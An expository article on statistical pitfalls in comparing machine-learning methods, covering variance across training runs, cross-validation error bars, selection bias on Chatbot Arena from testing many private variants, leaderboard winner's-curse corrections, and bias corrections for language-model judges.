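A benchmark score measures one trained model, but many research papers claim that one training method is better than another. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, illustrates the difference with two products. A company that makes instruments for classifying blood cells trains one classifier and installs it in every instrument, so it needs to know how accurate that classifier is. A company that makes an email program installs a learning algorithm that trains a separate junk filter on each user's messages, so it needs to know how accurate such filters are on average. The estimand for a claim about a training method is likewise expected performance over training sets and training runs.

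A neural network starts from random weights and sees its examples in random order, so the same method produces a different model each time. If researchers compare two methods by training only one model with each, the measured difference depends partly on chance, and testing the models on more questions doesn't reduce the error from training. This error resembles a bias in that respect, but it is still noise because averaging over more training runs reduces it. However, a training run usually costs far more than a test.

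### One hundred runs of Atari 100k

Atari 100k tests how well agents learn 26 video games by reinforcement learning from 100,000 steps of play in each, or two to three hours. Scores on each game are scaled so that an agent acting at random gets 0 and an average human gets 1. Researchers usually trained an agent three or five times per game, averaged the scores for each game, and reported the median of the 26 averages.

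In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five influential methods 100 times each on every game, training 13,000 agents in total. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100 to see which medians a typical paper could have reported. The medians varied widely, and some published ones were far above or below the average for their method. They estimated that a reliable median takes 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough.

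The median is also biased. Suppose three games have true scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, and the average for the middle game is either 0.1 or 0.7, with equal chances. The median of the three is then 0.2 or 0.7, which averages 0.45 instead of 0.4. As with the plug-in formula for pass@k, unbiased inputs give a biased result, and more runs reduce the bias. For a method called SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from the one with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's lead of 0.08 over another method, DrQ. The bias doesn't cancel in a comparison, because its size and direction vary from method to method.

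The new runs cast doubt on two published rankings, for different reasons. The method OTR had a higher published median than DER, but the 100 runs suggest that DER may be better. The published order was mostly due to noise. CURL had also appeared to beat DER, in a paper that used 20 runs, more than were used for any of the other four methods. But CURL's developers used a scoring procedure similar to reporting the best score during training, while the usual practice is to report the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues used CURL's procedure for DER, it scored far higher than CURL. More runs would not have removed this bias.

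In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The groups differed "significantly" (p = 0.0016). A valid test would give such a low value only about once in 600 comparisons of identical methods, so either the split was very unlucky or the test's assumptions failed. They also tried three published implementations of one method on the same task, with networks of the same size, and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. With more runs, they could have measured each implementation more precisely, but they still would not have known which one represents the method.

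### The interquartile mean and its estimand

Agarwal and colleagues recommend replacing the median with the *interquartile mean*. With 26 games and five runs, the analyst pools all 130 scores, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. An ordinary mean would give too much weight to extreme games. On a longer Atari test with 55 games, two methods scored above 50 on James Bond, which alone adds about 0.9 to the mean. The median has the opposite fault, because it depends on the sizes of only one or two game averages. The interquartile mean uses half of all the scores, so it varies less and can detect the same improvement with far fewer runs.

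The interquartile mean is more precise than the median, but it estimates a different quantity. The median describes a game in the middle of the list, while the interquartile mean averages the middle half of the runs pooled from all the games. The interquartile mean may not change if a method improves from very poor to poor on the hardest few games, and the scores it discards can come from different games for different methods. On the longer Atari test, the ranking of methods changed with the choice of summary. More runs would not settle such a disagreement, because the summaries measure different things.

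Agarwal and colleagues compute error bars with a *stratified bootstrap*, which resamples the runs separately within each game. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled interquartile means. Because the games stay fixed, the interval reflects randomness in training but not the choice of games, so it can't support a claim about video games in general.

In a check against 200 runs of DER, the intervals had good coverage with ten runs per game but were too narrow with three. This is partly because resampling N runs reproduces, on average, only (N − 1)/N of their variance, which makes the standard error of a mean about 18% too small with three runs.

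When they applied these tools to other benchmarks, they found reason to doubt many claims of progress. On six robot-control tasks, most methods did not consistently rank above the ones they had reportedly beaten. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, one method had only a 40% to 50% chance of outperforming a supposedly weaker one on a randomly chosen game.

A narrow confidence interval for average performance can still mislead someone who plans to train a single agent. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two standard methods 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. On one pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of one method's runs failed. At that rate, a set of three runs would include no failures 34% of the time, and a set of five runs 17% of the time. More runs narrow the confidence interval for the average but don't make any single run less likely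 to fail. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore recommend also reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs.

### Cross-validation is not ten experiments

Researchers often use cross-validation when they have too little data for a separate test set. With ten parts, or folds, the ten runs are not independent repetitions of an experiment, because any two training sets share eight ninths of their examples and every example is used for both training and testing.

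If ē is the average error over n examples in K folds, its variance is

Var(ē) = (1/n)·a₁ + ((n/K − 1)/n)·a₂ + ((n − n/K)/n)·a₃

Here a₁ is the variance of a single error, a₂ is the covariance between two errors in the same fold, which come from the same model, and a₃ is the covariance between two errors in different folds, whose models were trained on mostly the same data. The usual standard error includes only the first term. With 100 examples and ten folds, the three weights are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90, so a covariance between folds of only 1% of a₁ would nearly double the variance.

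Estimating the two covariances from the data does not work either. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every distribution of data. An unbiased estimator would have to combine the averages of the squared errors, of the products of two errors in the same fold, and of the products of two errors in different folds. If μ is the expected error, these averages have expected values a₁ + μ², a₂ + μ² and a₃ + μ², so there are four unknowns but only three averages to estimate them from.

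Weighting the averages as in the formula and adding them gives a sum with expectation Var(ē) + μ², because the weights add up to 1. The analyst then needs to subtract μ². But the only available estimate of μ is ē, and ē² equals that weighted sum, so the subtraction leaves zero.

The theorem applies to a single round of cross-validation with no assumptions about the data. The central limit theorem that Mackey presents avoids that result by assuming that the training method is stable. Its estimand is the average error of the K models trained during cross-validation.

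Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, show that the usual interval can fail badly on small samples. They simulated 90 examples with 1,000 features, of which only four mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The estimated variance was 2.65 times too small, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. Their remedy, *nested cross-validation*, holds out one fold, cross-validates on the rest, and compares that estimate with the error on the held-out fold. Repeating this over many splits shows how far off the estimates typically are, and the resulting intervals had roughly correct coverage in many of their examples.

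Bates and colleagues also proved that, for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise and fixed features, the cross-validation estimate is independent of the fitted model's true error. The estimate therefore does not tend to be higher when that model happens to be unusually bad. It is a better estimate of the average error over many training sets, so it suits Dietterich's email company better than the maker of blood-cell instruments.

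Common significance tests can fail for the same reason as the usual interval. Dietterich measured how often five tests reported a difference between algorithms that were equally accurate. One of them, a t test on the results of repeated random splits into training and test data, gave so many false positives that he advises never using it. An analyst can keep adding splits, which shrinks the computed standard error without adding any data. The t test on ten-fold cross-validation was the most powerful of the five but gave somewhat too many false positives.

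For algorithms that researchers can train only once, Dietterich recommends *McNemar's test*. If b test examples defeat only the first model and c defeat only the second, the test compares

(|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c)

with 3.84, the 5% threshold. Counts of 40 and 20 give 6.0, which is significant. The test ignores variation between training runs, so extending its result from the two models to the two methods requires an assumption that this variation is small. If ten runs of each algorithm are affordable, he recommends splitting the data in half five times, training on each half and testing on the other. The two training sets in each split then have no examples in common, though each contains only half of the data.

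### Which parts of the experiment to repeat

Researchers who repeat their training often change only the initial weights. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the variance this misses on five tasks, including image classification and the prediction of which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. They varied each source of randomness in training 200 times while holding the others fixed. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the examples or repeating the search for good hyperparameters. The total variation was about as large as the typical gap between one published record and the next.

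An ideal estimate would repeat everything, including the hyperparameter search. With T trials per search and k repetitions, that takes about kT training runs. A cheaper estimate searches once and reuses the settings, which takes only k + T. Its variance is

V/k + ((k − 1)/k)·ρV

where V is the variance of one result and ρ is the correlation between results that share the same fixed choices. However large k becomes, the variance can't fall below ρV. If ρ is 0.1, for example, even a thousand repetitions are no better than about ten independent ones.

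An estimate based on a single hyperparameter search improves if researchers vary everything else. When Bouthillier and colleagues changed only the initial weights, 100 repetitions gave an estimate about as good as at most two ideal repetitions would. When they also changed the data split, the order of examples and the other random choices, 100 repetitions were equivalent to between 2 and 100 ideal ones, depending on the task. These 100 repetitions took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for 100 ideal ones. Some bias remains because the chosen hyperparameters may suit one data split better than others, and this error affects every repetition. It would average out over many independent searches, but it remains in the results when a paper uses only one.

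They also simulated how often researchers would reach the right conclusion. Comparing single runs gave about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Averaging 50 runs and requiring a gap as large as a typical published improvement missed about 90%, because the required gap was about two standard deviations of a single run. The standard error of the gap between two averages of 50 runs is only 0.2 standard deviations, so a gap of one standard deviation failed the test even though it was five standard errors.

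Their own rule uses the chance that method A beats method B in a single paired run. They accept A as better if the confidence interval for this chance starts above 50% and ends above 75%. The rule gave about 5% false positives and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements.

### When only one language model is affordable

Developers rarely train a large language model twice with the same settings. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) describes repeating training runs with independent seeds as uncommon in comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The seeds in the AIME studies, by contrast, only changed the answers sampled from a finished model.

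Studies that repeated training runs found different amounts of variation. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across runs, but two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when only the initial weights changed. For fine-tuning, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between runs was about twice the sampling error that papers usually report.

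Fixing one source of randomness removes little of the variation between training runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Each figure comes from five runs and is uncertain by about a third.

If the standard deviation σ between runs is known, the difference between two single runs is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) uses this rule for speech models, but warns that its own σ, from six runs, is accurate only to an order of magnitude. The rule can also be applied to *ReScraper* (2026), a study of methods for cleaning web data. With 400 million parameters and five runs per method, the average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with a standard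 deviation of about 0.0037, which gives a threshold of 0.0103. The single runs in the main results differed by 0.0140, so the difference is significant at this size. The study did not repeat its runs of larger models, and applying the same σ to them assumes that their scores vary no more between runs than those of small models. The two outliers in *PolyPythias* are a reason to be cautious about that assumption.

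Pairing can help here too. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a preliminary training stage on models with 3 billion parameters, using three seeds. The baseline's average score ranged from 54.0 to 54.5, and the extra stage added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. But on a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have shown either a loss or a gain.

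Some researchers estimate σ from within one run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. The benchmarks with the most variation across these models were largely those with the most variation across the last checkpoints (saved versions) of a single run (R² = 0.82 for weights and 0.86 for order). Checkpoints can therefore identify the noisy benchmarks without extra training. But a high correlation does not mean that the two kinds of variation are equal in size.

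Repeating only the end of a training run also gives an incomplete estimate of the variation between runs. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of training with three different sets of data and found a standard deviation of 0.1 points in the average score. The three models shared the first nine tenths of training, so this figure excludes any variation that arose there.

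Extra checkpoints do not count as extra runs. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats them as repeated measurements of one run and clusters its standard errors accordingly. The same caution applies to Wang's comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, which averaged over successive versions of each model. The comparison is good evidence that one run produced better models, but it provides little evidence about whether the same training method would do better again if the runs were repeated.

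*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, accepts single runs for measurements such as speed, but not for a two-point gain in accuracy. It goes too far in suggesting that a small spread across prompts can show that the variation between training runs is small. Testing one trained model on a thousand prompts measures that model precisely, but doesn't show how much the results would change if it were trained again.

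A few repeated runs can also support a negative conclusion if the researchers report how large an improvement the data still allow. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* does this with three seeds per setting in most of its main comparisons. For one constraint on the weights, its 95% intervals rule out loss reductions greater than 0.0046 at 360 million parameters and 0.0025 at 3.1 billion. In another setting, one of the three runs diverged, meaning that training broke down, and the paper lists only the two that converged. The average of those two runs estimates how well the method performs when training succeeds, so it is too optimistic for a developer who can train the model only once.

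## Chatbot Arena and the selection of the best result

If a developer tests several models and publishes only the best score, that score will be too high on average, even if each test was unbiased. The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena and then Arena), a website that ranks language models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. AI companies cite the ranking when they release new models.

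Each model receives thousands of votes, so the sampling noise in a single rating is modest. However, the highest of many ratings is biased upward, because choosing it favors ratings that noise has raised. More votes reduce this bias.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Averaging each model's share of wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, instead use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each model m a rating θ_m and assumes that

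P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

The site rescales the ratings so that a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a vote. A 100-point lead then means winning 64% of votes, and a 10-point lead means winning 51.4%.

The site fits the ratings by maximum likelihood, choosing the ratings that make the observed votes most probable. With these ratings, each model's number of wins equals the number the formula predicts for its battles, counting a tie as half a win. A model that has won more often than predicted needs a higher rating. Only differences between ratings affect the predictions, so the site holds one model's rating fixed. Two models that were never paired can still be compared through shared opponents.

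Chiang and colleagues considered two ways to compute confidence intervals. One was the bootstrap. The other was the *sandwich* formula, which estimates the variance of the ratings from T votes as

H⁻¹VH⁻¹/T

Here H is the curvature of the average loss and V is the variance of one vote's contribution to its slope. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, H and V are equal and the formula reduces to the usual one. If the model is wrong, the sandwich formula is still valid in large samples. Chatbot Arena chose it because its intervals were narrower in large samples. In an example from *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking software, the top model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a rating of 1,124 and an interval from 1,118 to 1,131.

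Arena also reports a range of ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire intervals lie above its own, and its worst is the number of models, including the model itself, whose intervals aren't entirely below its own.

### When preferences do not follow the model

The formula assumes that the win rate in every matchup depends only on one rating per model. Suppose instead that A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. No set of ratings fits this cycle, so the estimator converges to the ratings that best fit the mix of battles that took place. If all pairs meet equally often, the three models tie. If 80% of battles are between A and B and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs, A is rated about 119 points above B, with C halfway between. If 80% are between B and C, B ranks first. More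 votes with the same mix of pairings make the ratings more precise but don't remove their dependence on that mix.

Chiang and colleagues correct for the schedule by dividing each vote's weight by the probability of drawing that pair. The estimand is then the best fit for a schedule in which all pairs meet equally often, which restores the tie in this example. But the estimand still depends on which models are in the pool. Adding an exact copy of B puts A first, because A now has two opponents it usually beats. The target in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) amounts to a model's average log-odds of winning against all the others. It also depends on the pool, though not on how often each pair met.

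The estimand also depends on who votes. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers. A high rating therefore reflects what those people prefer in a chat window, which may differ from what a hospital or a law firm needs.

### Private testing before Llama 4

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million battles and 243 models. They found that some developers had tested many anonymous variants at once and could choose which one to publish. Meta had 27 variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the vision leaderboard. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

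"The Leaderboard Illusion" also found that access to data was unequal. Google's and OpenAI's models received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received an estimated 29.7%. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Of the 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired.

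More battles give a developer a more precise rating and more examples of what voters ask. To test the value of such examples, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a fixed amount of training data and varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, but helped little on other tasks. A language model grades ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show how much human votes would have changed.

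Another problem in the Llama 4 episode was that the entry Meta submitted was not the model that people could download. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Even a perfect estimate of that entry's rating would not have been an estimate of the public model's rating.

### The best of 27 equal variants

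Suppose a developer submits K equally good variants with true rating θ, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard error s. The estimates are θ + sZ₁, …, θ + sZ_K, where each Z is a standard normal variable. The highest estimate has the expected value

E[max] = θ + s · E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)]

The chance that all K variables are below z is Φ(z)ᴷ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and this determines their expected maximum. For K = 27 the expected maximum is 2.00, so the published rating is too high by two standard errors on average.

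The usual 95% interval contains the true rating only if the largest Z is between −1.96 and 1.96, which has a probability of almost exactly 0.975²⁷, or 50%. The table gives the same calculation for other values of K. The last column assumes 3,000 votes per variant against equally strong opponents with known ratings and no ties, which makes the standard error 6.3 points.

| Variants tested | Bias (standard errors) | Coverage of the 95% interval | Bias (rating points) |
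|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 95% | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 78% | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 50% | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 28% | 14 |

Real variants differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead reflects better quality. If the true ratings vary as much as the errors do, about half of the winner's lead over the average variant is due to luck. Nobody outside Meta and the site knows the scores of the 27 variants, so the size of the bias in Llama 4's case is unknown.

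Singh and colleagues tested the effect on Chatbot Arena by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The intervals extended about 20 points in each direction, so a 17-point gap could easily be due to chance. A developer who published only the higher score would have benefited from that chance difference, which supports their argument.

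A fresh round of votes removes the bias. The developer picks the winner using the old votes, and the site rates it using only new ones. The new errors are independent of the choice, so their average is zero whichever variant won. If the site combines n₁ old votes with n₂ new ones instead, the remaining bias is

2s · n₁/(n₁ + n₂)

With 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, 7.6 of the original 12.7 points of bias remain. Reducing the bias to about one point takes 35,000 new votes. Using only the 2,000 new votes removes the bias but gives a standard error of 7.8 points.

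### The reply and the changes in policy

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing but report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fading to zero as new votes arrive. This is close to the 14 points in the table, and the same calculation would give 12 if a third of votes were ties. So LMArena is probably right about the typical size of the bias from luck alone, but 11 points is still enough to change the order of closely ranked models.

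LMArena also says its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It argues that helping developers find their best model is good. That is a fair defence of private testing, but it doesn't justify rating the best-scoring variant on the same votes that were used to select it.

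In its reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark a model's scores as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site introduced a "preliminary" tag in September 2025 for any model tested anonymously before release. The tag stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test multiple variants and withdraw them. If a model appears on the site before its general release, the developer must now confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. The site also keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had recommended. It has not adopted their proposals to publish every private score and to cap the number of variants tested at a time (they suggested three).

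A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. Neither version says whether the site discards the old votes when it removes the tag. It did discard earlier votes in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. The changelog gives no reason. Both versions also state that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however the site samples models. Reweighting corrects for how often each pair of models is compared, but not for a developer's choice of the luckiest variant.

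Arena has found other biases itself. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each effect to the Bradley-Terry formula so that these effects no longer distort the ratings.

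### Two votes out of 57,477

Even without private testing, a handful of votes can decide which model ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every set would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings. The refitting confirmed every reversal they report, but a smaller set might also change the leader.

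| Data | Votes removed | Total votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (human votes) | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, the two votes were losses by one version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those votes, that version overtook another version of GPT-4 for first place. Losses to weak opponents lower a rating the most because the formula predicts a win.

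This sensitivity differs from sampling error, which comes from chance and shrinks as votes accumulate. Huang and colleagues remove the votes that most support the leader, and the share they must remove to reverse a lead does not systematically change with the number of votes. For example, if A wins 505,000 of a million votes against B, its lead is 10 standard errors, but removing just over 1% of the votes, all wins for A, reverses it. If A wins 55 of 100 votes, its lead is one standard error, but reversing it requires removing 11% of the votes.

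The two-vote result is therefore less alarming than it may seem. Chance alone moves the number of wins in 5,000 evenly matched battles by about 35, so a lead that depends on two votes is practically a tie, and the confidence intervals would already show this. The result also doesn't mean that the two votes were mistaken. Huang and colleagues also found cases where the intervals put one model alone in first place, but removing a small share of votes ended its sole lead. Those cases are more worrying because readers would have treated the lead as settled.

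MT-bench was the most robust of the language model rankings. Huang and colleagues credit its expert voters and carefully written questions, but it also compares only six models, so the leader may have been further ahead of the second-place model.

### Record scores on other leaderboards

Any table sorted by score has a similar bias, even if every developer submits only one model. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate it for 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, where two models tied for first with 79.2%. Their method is a bootstrap with fewer tasks than the original test:

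1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, with replacement, and rank all the models on them.
2. Subtract the winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn ones.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences, and multiply by √(268/500) to adjust for the smaller number of tasks.

An ordinary bootstrap can fail here because a tiny change in scores can switch the order of nearly tied models. The estimated bias is 0.9 points, so the corrected score is 78.3%. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Some of the seven may still have been real improvements.

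If the 13 models in the leading group were equally good and had independent errors, the expected bias would be about 3 points. The estimate is lower partly because models tend to solve the same tasks. An easy set of tasks raises all their scores together and doesn't help any one of them win.

Xu and colleagues tested the correction by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and measuring the winner on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, it reduced the average error in the winning score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. But in the simulations in *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of choosing the best option in randomised experiments, drawing too few observations overcorrected the estimate, making it too low. When one option was clearly ahead, the uncorrected estimate often had the smallest mean squared error.

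These corrections use only the results in the table, so they can't account for settings or checkpoints that a developer tried and left out. A developer who tries 27 equally good settings on one benchmark and reports the best score benefits from luck, as does one who tests 27 variants on Chatbot Arena. The benefit is smaller if the settings succeed on the same questions. Safety testers who report the most successful of many attacks face a similar problem. Choosing among benchmarks also creates false findings. If a new method is no better than the old one, testing it on 20 independent benchmarks at the 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one significant result in its favour. Larger benchmarks would make the apparent gain smaller but no less likely to be significant.

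### Corrections, plans and retests

The simplest correction for multiple comparisons is the *Bonferroni* method, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. Six models form 15 pairs, so each difference must be significant at the 0.33% level, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.94 standard errors. The chance of any false findings is then at most 5%, whether or not the comparisons are independent, but real differences become harder to detect.

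*Closed testing* can detect more differences between models by ruling out combinations of errors that no ranking allows. For example, if A is no better than B and B is no better than C, then A cannot be better than C. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) tests every possible ordering of the models and accepts "A is better than B" only after rejecting every ordering that contradicts it.

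They also deal with repeated checks of the same leaderboard. They simulated six equally accurate models and checked the results 200 times as they arrived. Methods designed for a single check at the 5% level made at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs. Their remedy is based on an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and, on each question, bets a fixed share of it that model A will outscore model B. If A is no better, the gambler's money can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. An evaluator can therefore check after every question and stop at any time. With several models, the method averages such bets for each ordering. It requires all models to answer the same questions, so it doesn't apply to Chatbot Arena's votes.

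All these corrections require a full list of the comparisons, which private testing conceals. *Pre-specification* avoids the need for a correction if evaluators name one model, setting, benchmark and comparison before they see any results. Outsiders can check this only if the plan is public and dated.

Retesting the winner on fresh data works even if nobody knows how many versions the developer tried. If a benchmark has no new questions, the developer can choose the model on half of the existing ones and report its score on the other half. For a model near 79% on SWE-bench Verified, this raises the standard error from 1.8 to 2.6 points. The second half is no longer fresh once the developer uses scores on it to choose the next model.

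## Language models graded by other language models

A program can mark multiple-choice answers but not essays or advice, and human graders are slow and expensive. Developers therefore often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's answers, including in safety tests, where the judge identifies harmful answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the common practice of reporting the share of answers the judge accepts as if it were the tested model's accuracy.

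When a language model grades answers, its mistakes bias the score, and adding more questions does not remove the bias. Evaluators can correct the score using a sample of answers that people have also graded. This removes most of the bias but adds noise, because the human-graded sample is usually small.

### The judge as a diagnostic test

A medical test misses some patients who have a disease and raises false alarms about some who don't. An LLM judge makes the same two kinds of error. Its *sensitivity*, q₁, is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its *specificity*, q₀, is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. If the model's true accuracy is θ, the judge accepts a share q₁ of the correct answers and 1 − q₀ of the incorrect ones, so the expected score is

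p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) = (1 − q₀) + (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ

A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% understates the gap between a model that is right 70% of the time and one that is right 50% of the time. Out of every 100 answers from the first model, the judge accepts 63 of the 70 correct ones and 6 of the 30 incorrect ones, for a measured accuracy of 69%. From the second, it accepts 45 of the 50 correct answers and 10 of the 50 incorrect ones, for a measured accuracy of 55%, so the measured gap is 14 points instead of 20.

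The shrinkage factor, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is known as *Youden's J*. It is 0.7 here, 1 for a perfect judge, and 0 for a judge that accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often. This judge overrates models with accuracy below 67% and underrates models above that. At 67% its two kinds of error cancel, so a check on one model near that accuracy would find almost no bias, even though the judge shrinks every gap between models by 30%.

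### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the equation for θ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

θ̂ = (p̂ + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the reported 69%, this is (0.69 + 0.80 − 1)/0.70 = 70%. In practice the evaluator has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from a *calibration set*, a sample of answers graded by both the judge and people. With n answers graded only by the judge, and m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers in the calibration set, the variance is approximately

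[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

A weak judge shrinks the measured differences between models. Dividing by J restores their size but also magnifies the noise, so the variance has J² in its denominator. If J is 0.7, the standard error becomes 1.4 times as large. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, J is 0.2 and the standard error becomes five times as large.

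Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 human labels make the confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide. But the corrected accuracy in that example is zero, and they cut the interval off at zero, which makes it narrower. For the model with 70% accuracy, an interval that narrow would take about 350 human labels on randomly chosen answers, even if the judge graded an unlimited number of other answers. Without a judge, it would take about 320 human labels.

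### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) makes better use of the same human labels. It takes the judge's average over the large set and subtracts the judge's average error on the calibration set:

θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σ (judge's mark − human mark)

The estimate is unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes, provided the m calibration answers are a random sample of the answers under evaluation. A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight λ:

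θ̂ = ȳ + λ(p̂ − p̂_cal)

Here ȳ is the average human mark on the calibration set and p̂_cal is the judge's average on the same answers. With λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that λ = 1/J gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate. The methods therefore differ only in how much weight they give the judge, and PPI++ chooses the weight that minimises the variance. For the judge with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 more in the calibration set, the best weight is 0.57, while Rogan-Gladen uses 1.43.

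The table gives the resulting standard errors, in percentage points, for a true accuracy of 70%, calculated with the formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*.

| Estimate | Sensitivity 90%, specificity 80% | Both 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 1.5 (bias −1) | 1.6 (bias −16) |
| 200 human labels alone | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 4.0 | 19 |
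| PPI | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| PPI++ | 2.5 | 3.2 |

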